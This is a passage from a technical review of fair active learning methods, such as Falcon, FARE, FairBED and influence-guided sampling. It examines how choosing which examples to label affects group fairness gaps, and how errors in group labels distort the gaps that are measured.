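$L_g$ is the loss of group $g$ in the population, and $\bar{\theta}$ is the averaged parameters. $W$ limits how far the parameters can move, $K$ limits how steeply the loss can change, and $R$ is the largest error in measuring a group's loss on the comparison set. The middle term shrinks with every round, but $R$ depends mainly on the group with the fewest comparison labels, so more rounds can't make up for having too few labels in that group.

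In a faster version of the algorithm, the optimisation error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. This version uses all the training examples in every step, so it reduces computation but not the number of labels needed.

On 101,766 hospital records, sampling from the worst-off age group gave better results for the two oldest groups than ordinary training did. The experiments used fully labelled datasets, so they do not show how many labels the rule would save compared with random sampling.

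### Optimistic sampling

Always choosing the highest measured loss can neglect a group that seems to be doing well only because its few labels happened to be easy. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, address this with a rule that favours groups with uncertain losses. A simple version chooses the group with the highest value of

$$U_g = \hat{L}_g + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

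where $\hat{L}_g$ is the group's measured loss, $n_g$ is the number of labels bought for it, and $c$ sets the size of the allowance for uncertainty. Suppose men have a loss of 0.30 from 100 labels, and women have a loss of 0.28 from four. With $c=0.1$, the scores are 0.31 and 0.33, so the rule selects women even though their measured loss is lower. The method is called optimistic because it assumes that an uncertain choice may be more useful than it looks.

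In each round, the theoretical version of the algorithm collects two labels from the selected group, one to train the classifier and one to measure the group's loss. With a budget of 300 labels, only 150 train the classifier. This version also guarantees every group a minimum number of samples, which grows over time.

Shekhar and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently large budgets $n$, the excess loss of the worst-off group is at most of order

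$$\frac{mC}{\pi_{\min}^{1.5}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of groups, $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share in the best possible training mix, $d$ measures the complexity of the classifier, and $C$ depends on the problem. The researchers also prove that no sampling strategy can improve on the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate in general.

The guarantee concerns the best classifier for the mix of groups that the algorithm selects for labeling. A random sample keeps the population's mix, which may be wrong for min-max fairness however large the sample is. But a developer who knows everyone's group could correct this by giving some groups more weight in training. The theorem does not show that active sampling is better than random sampling followed by reweighting.

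It also assumes that every additional label from a group lowers that group's loss and that each group's own best classifier does worse on other groups. In a revised version of their paper, Abernethy and colleagues object that these assumptions, especially the second, often fail in practice.

Shekhar and colleagues compared their active sampling rule with random sampling from the population and with sampling equal numbers from each group. On a face dataset, where the classifier predicted sex and the groups were five ethnicities, their rule gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than both. The classifier did worst on Asian people, who made up only 14% of the photographs, so a random sample included few of them.

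On the Adult dataset, random sampling did about as well as active sampling because the group with the lowest accuracy, white men, already made up 63% of the data. Equal sampling did worse with few labels. All the methods eventually approached a worst-group accuracy of 80.5%.

A developer who wants equal true positive rates can misidentify the disadvantaged group by looking at overall accuracy, as in the earlier CelebA example. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Adult, ordinary training disadvantaged women, not men.

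### Falcon

*Falcon* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) targets subgroups instead of whole groups. If women have a lower true positive rate, Falcon searches for women with a positive outcome. For demographic parity, it can also search for members of the favoured group with a negative outcome. But the outcome is unknown until the developer has bought the label.

Falcon handles this by trial and error. It obtains the label of a woman who might have a positive outcome and adds her to the training set only if the label is positive. Otherwise, it postpones using her label. Postponed labels still count toward the budget because the developer has already paid for them.

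A repayment label is more informative when the classifier predicted that the woman would default, but such women are less likely to have repaid. Falcon sets this trade-off with a risk level $r$, selecting the woman whose predicted probability of repaying is closest to $1-r$. If the probabilities are accurate, buying 200 labels at $r=0.7$ would give about 60 usable ones, compared with about 140 at $r=0.3$.

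To choose the risk level, Falcon uses a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options gives the best rewards by trying them. Each round works as follows:

1. Measure fairness on a labelled validation set, and identify the subgroups to target.
2. Draw one combination of target subgroup and risk level, with higher probabilities for those that have worked well.
3. Buy a batch of labels, use those with the desired outcome and postpone the rest.
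4. Retrain the classifier, and treat any improvement in validation fairness as the reward.
5. Update the probabilities, giving half of the reward to neighbouring risk levels for the same subgroup.

With $K$ options, the bandit draws option $i$ with probability

$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K},$$

and after a reward $\rho$ between 0 and 1 it multiplies $w_i$ by $\exp(\gamma\rho/(p_iK))$. The term $\gamma/K$ ensures that every option keeps some chance of selection. Dividing the reward by $p_i$ compensates for options that the bandit rarely tries. A developer can also have Falcon use an ordinary active learning rule in some rounds, which favours accuracy over fairness.

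Tae and colleagues tested Falcon on census data. The TravelTime task is to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The Employ task is to predict whether a person is employed, with disability as the sensitive attribute. The table shows the gap between groups after acquiring 4,000 labels. Equal opportunity is measured as the difference in true positive rates between groups.

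| Dataset and measure | Before buying labels | FAL | FAL with postponing | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelTime, demographic parity | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| TravelTime, equal opportunity | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Employ, demographic parity | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Employ, equal opportunity | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Falcon reduced the gap far more than FAL, but adding the postponement rule to FAL provided much of the same benefit. The bandit mattered less than this rule. On TravelTime, a simple version of Falcon with a fixed risk level had a demographic parity gap of 0.11 with postponing and 0.86 without it.

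Postponing changes the mix of outcomes in the training data as well as the number of women. Suppose the lender buys labels for 100 women, 40 of whom repaid, and trains only on those 40. Every woman in the new data repaid, so the classifier will approve more women. This can close the gap, but it reduced accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in the experiments. Postponing can also waste most of the budget. On TravelTime, the simple version postponed about 2,900 of its 4,000 labels.

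None of the rival methods, including random sampling, significantly improved fairness at the same budget, although the results for random sampling appear only in charts. The comparison is incomplete because random sampling used every label purchased. Tae and colleagues did not test drawing women at random and postponing those with the unwanted outcome, so their results do not show how much Falcon's choice of individuals adds.

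Most of the experiments also used far more labels than a small budget allows. The TravelTime experiment started with 2,446 labelled examples for training and another 2,446 for validation. The COMPAS experiment was smaller but still used 788 labels, with 294 for initial training, 294 for validation and 200 added by Falcon. Falcon reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.64 to 0.14, compared with 0.61 for FAL.

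### Meeting a fairness tolerance with few labels

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, start without a large labelled dataset. Their method, FARE (Fair Active Randomized Exploration), seeks the most accurate classifier whose gap in the population stays below a chosen tolerance $\tau$. It works as follows:

1. Buy labels for a random batch of people.
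2. Make ten copies of the labelled data, and reverse each outcome label with a probability of 10%.
3. Train a classifier on each copy, subject to the fairness constraint.
4. Draw about half of the next batch from people on whom these classifiers disagree, and the other half equally from the two groups.
5. Buy the labels and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Train the final classifier on all the labels, using weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

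The disagreement half improves accuracy by selecting people near the decision boundary. The equal half ensures that FARE can measure the gap, since the disagreement rule might otherwise leave out a small group.

A classifier that barely meets the tolerance $\tau$ on the labelled sample may exceed it in the population. FARE therefore trains with the stricter tolerance $\tau - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels collected so far. With $\tau=0.10$, the stricter tolerance is zero after 100 labels and 0.05 after 400. In a test on drug-use data, the classifier met the tolerance $\tau$ only when trained with this margin.

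The margin is a rule of thumb. Camilleri and colleagues prove that, for a random sample, the sample and population gaps differ by at most

$$\frac{8\sqrt{2\ln(2/\gamma)}}{q\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$, ignoring a smaller term, where $q$ is the share of the rarest subgroup in the sample. At 95% confidence with four equal subgroups, it would take about three million labels to reduce this bound to 0.05. The theorem explains why small subgroups cause trouble, but it can't certify a classifier trained on a few hundred labels.

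The researchers compared FARE with random selection under the same fairness constraint and margin. They also tested FAL and PANDA, a method by Sharaf and co-authors (2022) that learns its own selection rule. PANDA repeatedly trains a classifier on a subset of already labelled data and adjusts the rule to balance accuracy with fairness. It needs a large starting set, and its original experiments on Adult assumed 3,000 labels, according to Camilleri and colleagues.

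The table shows accuracy and the true positive rate gap at the end of each run, averaged over 100 runs (50 for PANDA). The target gap was 0.10.

| Dataset | FARE | Random with fair training | FAL | PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 83.1%, 0.098 | 82.5%, 0.100 | 83.2%, 0.144 | 79.0%, 0.131 |
| Bank marketing | 81.5%, 0.042 | 81.3%, 0.047 | 81.3%, 0.047 | 80.1%, 0.054 |
| German credit | 66.8%, 0.097 | 66.6%, 0.104 | 67.2%, 0.124 | 66.4%, 0.069 |
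| Adult | 83.6%, 0.065 | 83.1%, 0.068 | 83.2%, 0.102 | 76.6%, 0.109 |
| COMPAS | 64.3%, 0.088 | 64.6%, 0.099 | 66.6%, 0.304 | 57.8%, 0.110 |
| Communities and crime | 95.9%, 0.055 | 95.0%, 0.074 | 95.5%, 0.066 | 91.4%, 0.145 |

Random selection with fair training came close to FARE on every dataset, with accuracy differing by at most 0.9 percentage points. Random selection needed 1.4 to 2 times as many labels as FARE to reach the same final accuracy on the drug, Adult and crime datasets, but there was little difference on bank marketing and COMPAS.

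This comparison with random sampling is more informative than those for FAL and Falcon because both methods used the same training. It also suggests that the fairness constraint did more to control the gap than the choice of examples did. On COMPAS, random selection with fair training had a gap of 0.099, while FAL, which has no such constraint, had a gap of 0.304.

However, the experiments did not include random selection with equal numbers from each group. FARE already selects half of its later examples this way, which might provide part of its benefit. In a test on artificial data with one very small group, removing that half raised FARE's gap from 0.095 to 0.123, the same as for ordinary random selection. FARE's accuracy on these data was only 58.8%, compared with 90.0% for FAL, whose gap was 0.402. Meeting a strict tolerance for the gap can therefore greatly reduce accuracy.

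### Fairness-weighted entropy for brain scans

Danaee and colleagues extended fair selection to medical image segmentation in May 2026. Labeling a brain scan for segmentation means outlining a structure in it, which takes an expert much longer than giving a yes-or-no label. The researchers generated 312 artificial scans in two equal groups and changed the shape of the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain, in one group only.

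They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines match perfectly and 0 when they do not overlap. The selection rule scores a scan from group $g$ by

$$\text{score} = w_g\hat{H}, \qquad w_g = \frac{e^{z_g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_g = \frac{\overline{D}-\overline{D}_g}{\sigma}.$$

$\hat{H}$ is the model's average entropy near the predicted caudate, $\overline{D}_g$ is the group's mean Dice score on the labelled scans, and $\overline{D}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for all labelled scans. If the two groups have mean Dice scores of 0.80 and 0.90, and the overall mean is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The rule would then rank a scan from the higher-scoring group above one from the other group only if its entropy were more than seven times as high.

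The researchers started with ten labelled scans and ended with 86. When the shape changes were large, the groups' Dice scores differed by 0.018 with this rule, compared with 0.069 with ordinary entropy sampling over the whole scan. When the changes were small, the rule reduced the difference by about 86%. Measuring entropy only near the caudate, without the group weights, did almost as well on a measure that combines performance and fairness. Entropy over the whole scan favoured the easier group.

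At the same budget, random selection often had the best overall Dice score, especially early on, but a larger difference between groups than the new rule.

Another experiment shows that the gap between groups can shrink with little improvement for the worse-off group. With 126 training scans split equally between the groups, the Dice scores were 0.88 for altered scans and 0.93 for unaltered ones. With 126 altered scans, they were 0.89 and 0.88. The gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.01 mainly because performance on unaltered scans fell. Abernethy and colleagues call this levelling down, and prefer min-max fairness because it lowers performance for better-off groups only when this helps the worst-off group.

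### When more data does not close the gap

Buying more labels from the worst-off group helps if the classifier has seen too few of its members. It helps much less if the group's outcomes are harder to predict. A rough model of a group's error after $n_g$ labels is

$$e_g(n_g) = b_g + \frac{c_g}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $b_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data and $c_g$ measures how much a shortage of data adds. Suppose $b$ is 0.05 for men and 0.15 for women, $c$ is 1 for both, and labels from one group do not affect the other.

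| Labels for men | Labels for women | Men's error | Women's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The 300 extra labels for women halve the gap, but only while the lender has few labels for men. Once both groups have enough data, the gap stays near 0.10.

Noisy outcomes can cause such a difference. If the lender's records are wrong for 10% of women and 2% of men, a classifier that predicted every real outcome correctly would seem to have error rates of 10% and 2%. Buying more labels from the same records would not change this, but asking a second expert to check the labels might.

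Weak features can have the same effect. For example, if women tend to have shorter credit histories, many women who repaid may look identical in the data to women who defaulted. No classifier could then separate them, and the lender would need better information about each woman rather than data on more women. A model can also be too simple. On the Adult dataset, Shekhar and colleagues found that logistic regression could reach at most about 80.5% accuracy for white men, even when trained only on them.

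A rule that always samples the group with the highest loss will keep spending money on that group even if its accuracy has stopped improving. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some examples from the whole population instead. Shekhar and colleagues add a term to their rule that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. To calculate it, they compare every earlier accuracy with every later one and subtract the number of decreases from the number of increases. For accuracies of 0.70, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.78, there are five increases and one decrease, so the result is 4.

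In a test on artificial data where one group quickly reached its maximum accuracy, the new rule gave similar accuracy for that group and about four percentage points more for the other. With a small budget, however, it is hard to tell whether a group has stopped improving. If a group has 100 test labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, which could easily hide a useful gain from the last batch.

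## Selecting when group membership appears only on labelling, or never

In the health survey described in the introduction, the researcher learns a person's diagnosis and sex only when the questionnaire comes back, so a selection rule can't target women or people who are ill. It can use only the features already on file, such as age and postcode, and the questionnaires returned so far. Quotas by outcome or group are impossible too, so the simplest alternative is plain random selection.

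Hedman and colleagues released FairBED, a method for this setting, in June 2026 and revised it in October. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing measurements by how much information they are likely to provide. Most methods described so far are designed to make one classifier fairer. FairBED is instead designed to collect a dataset from which any classifier would learn a lot about the outcome and little about the group.

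### Expected information gain

Information gain is the amount by which new data reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy. Suppose a model gives a future patient a 50% chance of having diabetes, which is an entropy of 1 bit. A questionnaire from a similar person would move this estimate to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Either answer leaves an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits. The researcher can calculate it before sending the questionnaire because it averages over the possible answers.

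FairBED scores candidate $i$ by

$$R_i = I(y_i;\, y_*) - \beta P_i.$$

The first term is the expected information that the candidate's outcome label $y_i$ provides about the outcome $y_*$ of a future person, averaged over 200 people drawn from the pool. $P_i$ is a penalty for information about the group, and $\beta$ sets its weight. There are three versions of the penalty:

| Penalty | What it measures |
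|---|---|
| Group | How much the questionnaire would help to guess a future person's sex from their features |
| Link | How much it would increase the value of knowing someone's sex when predicting their diagnosis from their features |
| Both | The sum of the two |

The first two penalties can differ. Suppose the researcher already knows that half the people with certain features are women. Another questionnaire from one of these people adds nothing about how those features relate to sex, so the group penalty is zero. But the questionnaire may still help show that the women among them are ill more often than the men, and the link penalty would count that information.

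Removing the link does not guarantee demographic parity. If men and women differ in age, and age predicts the diagnosis, a classifier that ignores sex will still give the two groups different average predictions. Hedman and colleagues prove that the remaining gap is at most the total variation distance between the groups' features. This distance is 0 if both groups have the same mix of features and 1 if they have none in common. They also recommend leaving proxies for the group, such as postcodes, out of the models that score candidates, but in their own experiments they treat every feature as acceptable.

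### Why one model has to predict both labels

Suppose 100 people with identical features return questionnaires, and 45 of the 50 women and five of the 50 men are ill. A model of diagnosis alone estimates a 50% chance of illness, and a model of sex alone estimates a 50% chance of being a woman. Multiplying these estimates treats sex and illness as independent and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. A joint model estimates 45% for ill women, 5% for healthy women, 5% for ill men and 45% for healthy men. Under this model, learning someone's sex reduces the entropy of their diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.47.

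With separate models, the measured link is zero for every possible dataset, so even a random sample would appear to have no link. Hedman and colleagues therefore use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and define one class for each combination of outcome and group. Decision trees with two outputs would have the same problem as separate models, because each leaf stores the proportions for the two labels separately.

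### Tests on three datasets

The researchers compared FairBED with random selection and uncertainty sampling on three datasets.

| Dataset | Outcome | Group | Pool | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Simulated | Simulated | 3,000 | 200 |
| Census | Income above 50,000 dollars | Sex | 6,026 | 400 |
| Student Graduation | Graduation | Gender | 2,433 | 400 |

Each purchase revealed both labels, so 400 purchases provided 400 group labels as well as 400 outcomes. The results are averages over 24 runs.

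To measure the link, the researchers trained a forest that also received the group label. They then ran it twice for each person, once with the label set to each group. The attribute sensitivity is the average absolute difference between the two predictions. Their demographic parity gap compares average predicted probabilities instead of shares of positive predictions. The table shows the Census results.

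| Selection | Accuracy | Attribute sensitivity | Accuracy of guessing sex | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9% | 0.059 | 75.4% | 0.244 |
| Uncertainty sampling (entropy) | 84.1% | 0.086 | 75.5% | 0.181 |
| Information gain, no penalty | 83.8% | 0.073 | 75.8% | 0.238 |
| FairBED, group penalty, weight 1 | 80.8% | 0.061 | 70.6% | 0.218 |
| FairBED, group penalty, weight 10 | 79.6% | 0.055 | 66.3% | 0.179 |
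| FairBED, link penalty, weight 1 | 80.1% | 0.042 | 71.9% | 0.230 |
| FairBED, link penalty, weight 10 | 74.1% | 0.033 | 68.0% | 0.171 |
| FairBED, both penalties, weight 1 | 75.6% | 0.030 | 65.5% | 0.178 |
| FairBED, both penalties, weight 10 | 66.6% | 0.025 | 62.0% | 0.116 |

Uncertainty sampling ignores group membership, but it had a smaller demographic parity gap than random selection on all three datasets and was slightly more accurate on each. The gap was 0.193 compared with 0.232 on the synthetic data, and 0.108 compared with 0.166 on Student Graduation. In the ReSGrAL experiments on Adult, however, uncertainty sampling sometimes widened the gap. On Census it also raised attribute sensitivity by almost half, so a researcher must decide which measure matters.

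On Census, FairBED has little advantage over uncertainty sampling if demographic parity is the only fairness goal. With both penalties and a weight of 1, its demographic parity gap was almost the same as uncertainty sampling's, but its accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower. Some of uncertainty sampling's advantage may come from how the researchers measured the gap, as a difference in average probabilities. A forest trained mostly on ambiguous cases may give everyone probabilities closer to 50%, which would shrink that difference without necessarily changing any decisions.

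Attribute sensitivity can also be low because a model has learned very little. Hedman and colleagues therefore compared FairBED with random samples of different sizes that gave the same accuracy. At equal accuracy, the link penalty reduced attribute sensitivity by up to 17% on the synthetic data, 26% on Census and 33% on Student Graduation. The group penalty reduced the accuracy of guessing the group by up to 5.5 percentage points on Census and 1.8 on the synthetic data.

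These are the largest reductions among the weights tested, and methods can need different numbers of labels to reach the same accuracy. On Census, FairBED with the link penalty and a weight of 1 needed 400 labels to reach 80.1% accuracy. Random selection ended at 82.9%, so it presumably passed 80.1% with fewer labels.

### The cost of high weights

The Census data contain equal numbers of high and low incomes, so guessing would be right half the time. With both penalties and a weight of 10, FairBED beat guessing by only about half as much as random selection did. Its results also varied much more between runs. Its standard error of 2.2 percentage points over 24 runs implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with less than one point for random selection. A researcher who runs the survey once could therefore get a much worse result than the average.

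Accuracy falls partly because FairBED avoids the most informative cases. It tends to select people whose group is easy to predict from their features or whose outcome is nearly certain. The resulting data vary less in the features that distinguish the groups, and some of these features may be legitimate predictors. The score does not require a balance between groups, so in principle FairBED could collect data from only one group.

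That did not happen on Student Graduation, where men made up 35% of a random sample and 32% to 40% of the samples selected with the group or link penalty. However, with the link penalty at a weight of 10, accuracy fell by about ten points for both groups, from 81.5% to 71.3% for women and from 82.8% to 72.4% for men, so the difference between them hardly changed.

Another drawback appears in the synthetic data, where the simulation gives group membership a real effect on the outcome. I estimate that this effect changes the outcome's probability by about 0.26 on average.

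A forest trained on 200 random labels had an attribute sensitivity of 0.200, fairly close to this. With the link penalty and a weight of 10, it was only 0.083. The effect still exists in the population, but the data no longer show it clearly. Hedman and colleagues accept that such data are of little use for estimating or correcting a direct effect of the group. A survey that also has to document inequality therefore needs a separate random sample.

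The reduction did carry over to other kinds of model. When the researchers trained a neural network and boosted trees on the synthetic data that FairBED had selected with a forest, attribute sensitivity again fell steadily as the weight increased. Across the three kinds of model, it was 43% to 57% lower at a weight of 10 than without a penalty.

### Influence-guided sampling

FairBED still records every respondent's group. Fair influential sampling (FIS), Pang and colleagues' method, collects only outcome labels and takes its group information from a separate validation set.

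FIS estimates how one training step on a candidate would change the classifier's results on the validation set. A step on example $z$ moves the classifier's weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\eta$ the step size. The resulting change in unfairness is approximately

$$\text{Infl}_{\text{fair}}(z) \approx -\eta \sum_{v \in V} \nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\phi(v),$$

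where $V$ is the validation set and $\phi$ is a smooth version of the chosen fairness gap. Replacing $\phi$ with $\ell$ gives the influence on the validation loss. Negative values are improvements. The formula uses the groups of the people in $V$ but not the candidate's.

In an invented example with two weights and a step size of 0.01, the validation gradients add up to (3, 1) for unfairness and (1, 1) for the loss.

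| Candidate | Gradient | Influence on unfairness | Influence on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| B | (−1, 2) | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | (2, −3) | −0.03 | +0.01 |

FIS would select candidate A, because B would make the classifier less fair and C would make it less accurate.

### Guessing the missing outcome

The candidate's gradient depends on its outcome, which is unknown before labelling, so FIS tries each possible outcome and uses the one with the smallest absolute influence on the validation loss. With two classes, this is always the outcome the classifier gives the higher probability.

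A wrong guess about repayment can give the estimated influence the wrong sign. The gradient is proportional to $p-y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of repayment and $y$ is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. If $p=0.8$, this factor is −0.2 for a borrower who repaid and 0.8 for one who defaulted. If the guess was repayment but the borrower defaulted, the true influence would have the opposite sign to the estimate and be four times as large, so a borrower who seemed likely to make the classifier fairer would make it less fair.

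FIS checks each example again after obtaining its label, and keeps the example only if it still improves both measures. It continues until it has kept enough examples, so some labels go unused. If 76% of its guesses were right, filling a round of 256 examples would take about 337 labels. The budgets in the experiments appear to count only the examples that FIS kept.

### Results against random selection

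Pang and colleagues tested FIS on CelebA with sex as the sensitive attribute, Adult with age, and COMPAS with race. They ran FIS separately for each fairness measure. The table shows the gaps for random selection and then for FIS, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Demographic parity | True positive rate | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: young | 0.158, 0.104 | 0.075, 0.041 | 0.156, 0.118 |
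| CelebA: big nose | 0.177, 0.089 | 0.190, 0.046 | 0.167, 0.062 |
| Adult: high income | 0.209, 0.214 | 0.127, 0.113 | 0.133, 0.143 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 0.305, 0.299 | 0.253, 0.241 | 0.256, 0.252 |

FIS's accuracy was never more than 0.3 percentage points below that of random selection. FIS reduced the gaps considerably on both CelebA tasks, but the results varied widely between runs. On the big-nose task, for example, the demographic parity gap was 0.089 ± 0.076. FIS made almost no difference on COMPAS, and on Adult it did slightly worse than random selection on two of the three measures.

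### The cost moves to the validation set

The FIS validation sets had group labels for 1,996 people in CelebA, 1,800 in Adult and 247 in COMPAS, while APOD's experiments used 23 to 37 group labels for training. FIS doesn't need group labels for the people it selects, but it first needs them for many other people. It also used far more outcome labels than a small budget allows. On CelebA, it started with about 3,300 labelled images and added 256 per round, usually for 10 to 20 rounds.

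A developer with such a validation set could also train on it directly. Pang and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on randomly selected examples, then training it further on the validation set with a fairness penalty. The table shows accuracy and the gap for some of their results.

| Task and measure | Random | Random, then validation set | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 74.5%, 0.236 | 76.2%, 0.161 | 75.1%, 0.205 |
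| Adult, equalized odds | 74.8%, 0.151 | 78.8%, 0.131 | 75.0%, 0.125 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 69.6%, 0.316 | 60.4%, 0.136 | 68.8%, 0.316 |
| CelebA (attractive), true positive rate | 70.8%, 0.253 | 69.9%, 0.366 | 69.5%, 0.148 |

FIS made much better use of the validation set on CelebA, but on Adult, direct training gave a more accurate classifier with a smaller demographic parity gap than FIS did, without any active selection.

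Smaller validation sets cost less to label but give a weaker signal. With about 400 CelebA images instead of 1,996, the true positive rate gap rose on all four tasks the researchers tested, for instance from 0.043 to 0.097 for youth and from 0.129 to 0.300 for big noses. The problem would probably be worse for a rare subgroup such as blond men, since 400 random images would include only about three.

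On COMPAS, reducing the validation set to about 12 people left the equalized odds gap almost unchanged, at 0.252 compared with 0.257. FIS had barely improved on random selection there, so this probably means the validation set was contributing little rather than that 12 people are enough.

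## Who supplies the group labels, and what their errors do

Most of the experiments described so far treated purchased group labels as correct. In practice, a developer has to get them from someone, and the source affects what the labels mean, how often they are wrong and whether the developer can legally collect them.

### Sources of group labels

| Source | What the label records | Likely errors | Main cost |
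|---|---|---|---|
| The person concerned | Identity | Refusals, and categories that do not fit | Contacting people |
| An annotator who sees a photo or text | How the person appears to others | Ambiguous cases | Paid time for each example |
| Linked records, such as a census or hospital file | Identity or an official's judgement, at an earlier date | Wrong matches and outdated entries | Access and legal approval |
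| Inference from name and address | The probability of belonging to a group | People who live mainly among another group | Little per person |
| A language or vision model | A guess at appearance or identity | Often uneven between groups | Little per person, plus checking |

A person's identity and appearance can differ, and which one to label depends on the purpose. If landlords choose tenants from photographs, how an applicant looks to them may matter most. A legal audit of lending needs the category the law protects. Wang, Yin and colleagues give the example of Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software. The study used skin type rather than race because racial categories change over time and between places, and people within one category can look very different.

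Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the best-known method for inferring group labels from names and addresses, uses census data to estimate the probability that someone with a given surname and location belongs to each racial group. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) mentions it as one way to get approximate labels when the real ones are missing.

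No source has a fixed error rate, and an average can hide large differences between groups. The CelebA attribute predictor described earlier, for example, was much less accurate for blond men than for blond women. Newer general-purpose models may be much more accurate, but a developer would still need to check their labels against the answers of a random sample of people, separately for each group. If 10 of 100 answers disagree with the model, the standard error of the estimated error rate is three percentage points. Collecting those 100 answers also uses part of the annotation budget.

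### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Suppose a lender approves 50% of women and 70% of men, and the two groups are the same size. Annotators record 10% of the women as men and 10% of the men as women, so a tenth of each recorded group really belongs to the other. The measured approval rates are

$$0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.52 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.68.$$

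The real gap is 0.20, but the lender observes 0.16. When the two groups are the same size and a fraction $e$ of each group's labels are wrong, the observed gap is the real gap multiplied by $1-2e$.

The same error rate shrinks the measured gap more when one group is small. If women make up only 5% of customers, the men wrongly recorded as women outnumber the correctly recorded women, and only 32% of the people recorded as women are women. The gap of 0.20 would be measured as about 0.06.

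These calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Inference from addresses may violate this assumption. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 minority applicants and 70 of 100 majority applicants. The inference mislabels ten approved minority applicants from rich areas as majority, and ten refused majority applicants from poor areas as minority. The measured approval rates are now 40% and 80%. The error rate is still 10% in each direction, but the gap has doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points.

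If the errors are unrelated to the decisions and the lender knows how common they are, it can correct for them. Let $\eta_0$ be the probability that a woman's record lists her as a man, and $\eta_1$ the probability of the reverse. Let $w_a$ be the share of all customers recorded in group $a$, and $u_a$ the share who are both recorded in group $a$ and approved. For two groups, the estimate by Celis and colleagues of women's real approval rate is

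$$\frac{(1-\eta_1)u_0 - \eta_1 u_1}{(1-\eta_1)w_0 - \eta_1 w_1} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.26 - 0.1 \times 0.34}{0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.50,$$

using the numbers from the example with equal groups.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. In this example it multiplies the standard error of the gap by 1.25, so 200 labels with 10% errors give about as precise an estimate as 128 correct ones. Uncertainty about the error rate makes the estimate less certain still. The corrected gap should be 0.19 if the true rate is 7% instead of 10%, and 0.22 if it is 13%.

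### Why active selection can raise the error rate

Examples that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) assume that the chance of a wrong label rises with the model's uncertainty and falls with the labeller's accuracy. They study class labels in general, but the assumption seems reasonable for annotators who judge someone's group from a photograph. The max-min rule selects faces unlike those already annotated, and entropy sampling selects people whose group the attribute predictor cannot determine.

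Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of typical faces and 30% of ambiguous ones, and a tenth of the pool is ambiguous. The label error rate would be 7.5% in a random sample and 17.5% in a sample from an active method that chose ambiguous faces half the time. If the groups were equal in size and the true gap between them was 0.20 for both kinds of face, the measured gap would be 0.17 in the random sample and 0.13 in the active one. Correcting the active sample with the random sample's error rate would raise its measured gap only to 0.15, so the developer should check the labels of the selected examples separately.

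Ahadi and colleagues' method, OLAS, sends each example to one labeller and chooses the pairing that minimises the largest expected error rate. This gives the most ambiguous examples to the most accurate labellers, because giving a harder example to a weaker labeller could never lower the largest error rate. OLAS had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most of the researchers' tests.

This problem is much smaller when people report their own group, because a woman with unusual bank records still knows her sex. A developer could ask people directly in ambiguous cases and use annotators for the rest, but some labels would then record how people identify and others how they appear to annotators.

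### Fair training with noisy labels

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested 14 classifiers on four datasets. They reversed each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, trained the classifiers on the altered data and measured bias using the original sex labels. The three methods designed for noisy labels did not consistently beat the others. Two ordinary fairness methods performed well throughout, including one that reweights each combination of group and outcome.

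One reason may be that random errors make a gap look smaller than it is but neither hide it completely nor create one where none exists. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, prove a result of this kind for labels with random errors that still carry some information. If a classifier does not use the recorded group as a feature, it satisfies equalized odds for the recorded groups in the whole population exactly when it does for the real groups.

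This cannot fully explain the results of Ghosh and colleagues. When the chance of reversal is 50%, the recorded sex contains no information about the true sex, yet most of the methods still came close to equalized odds. Something other than the labels must have kept the gap small. Even ordinary training came close on two of the four datasets. The bias measure also averages signed differences, which can cancel out. Every training example had a group label, which makes the results less relevant to a budget of 200.

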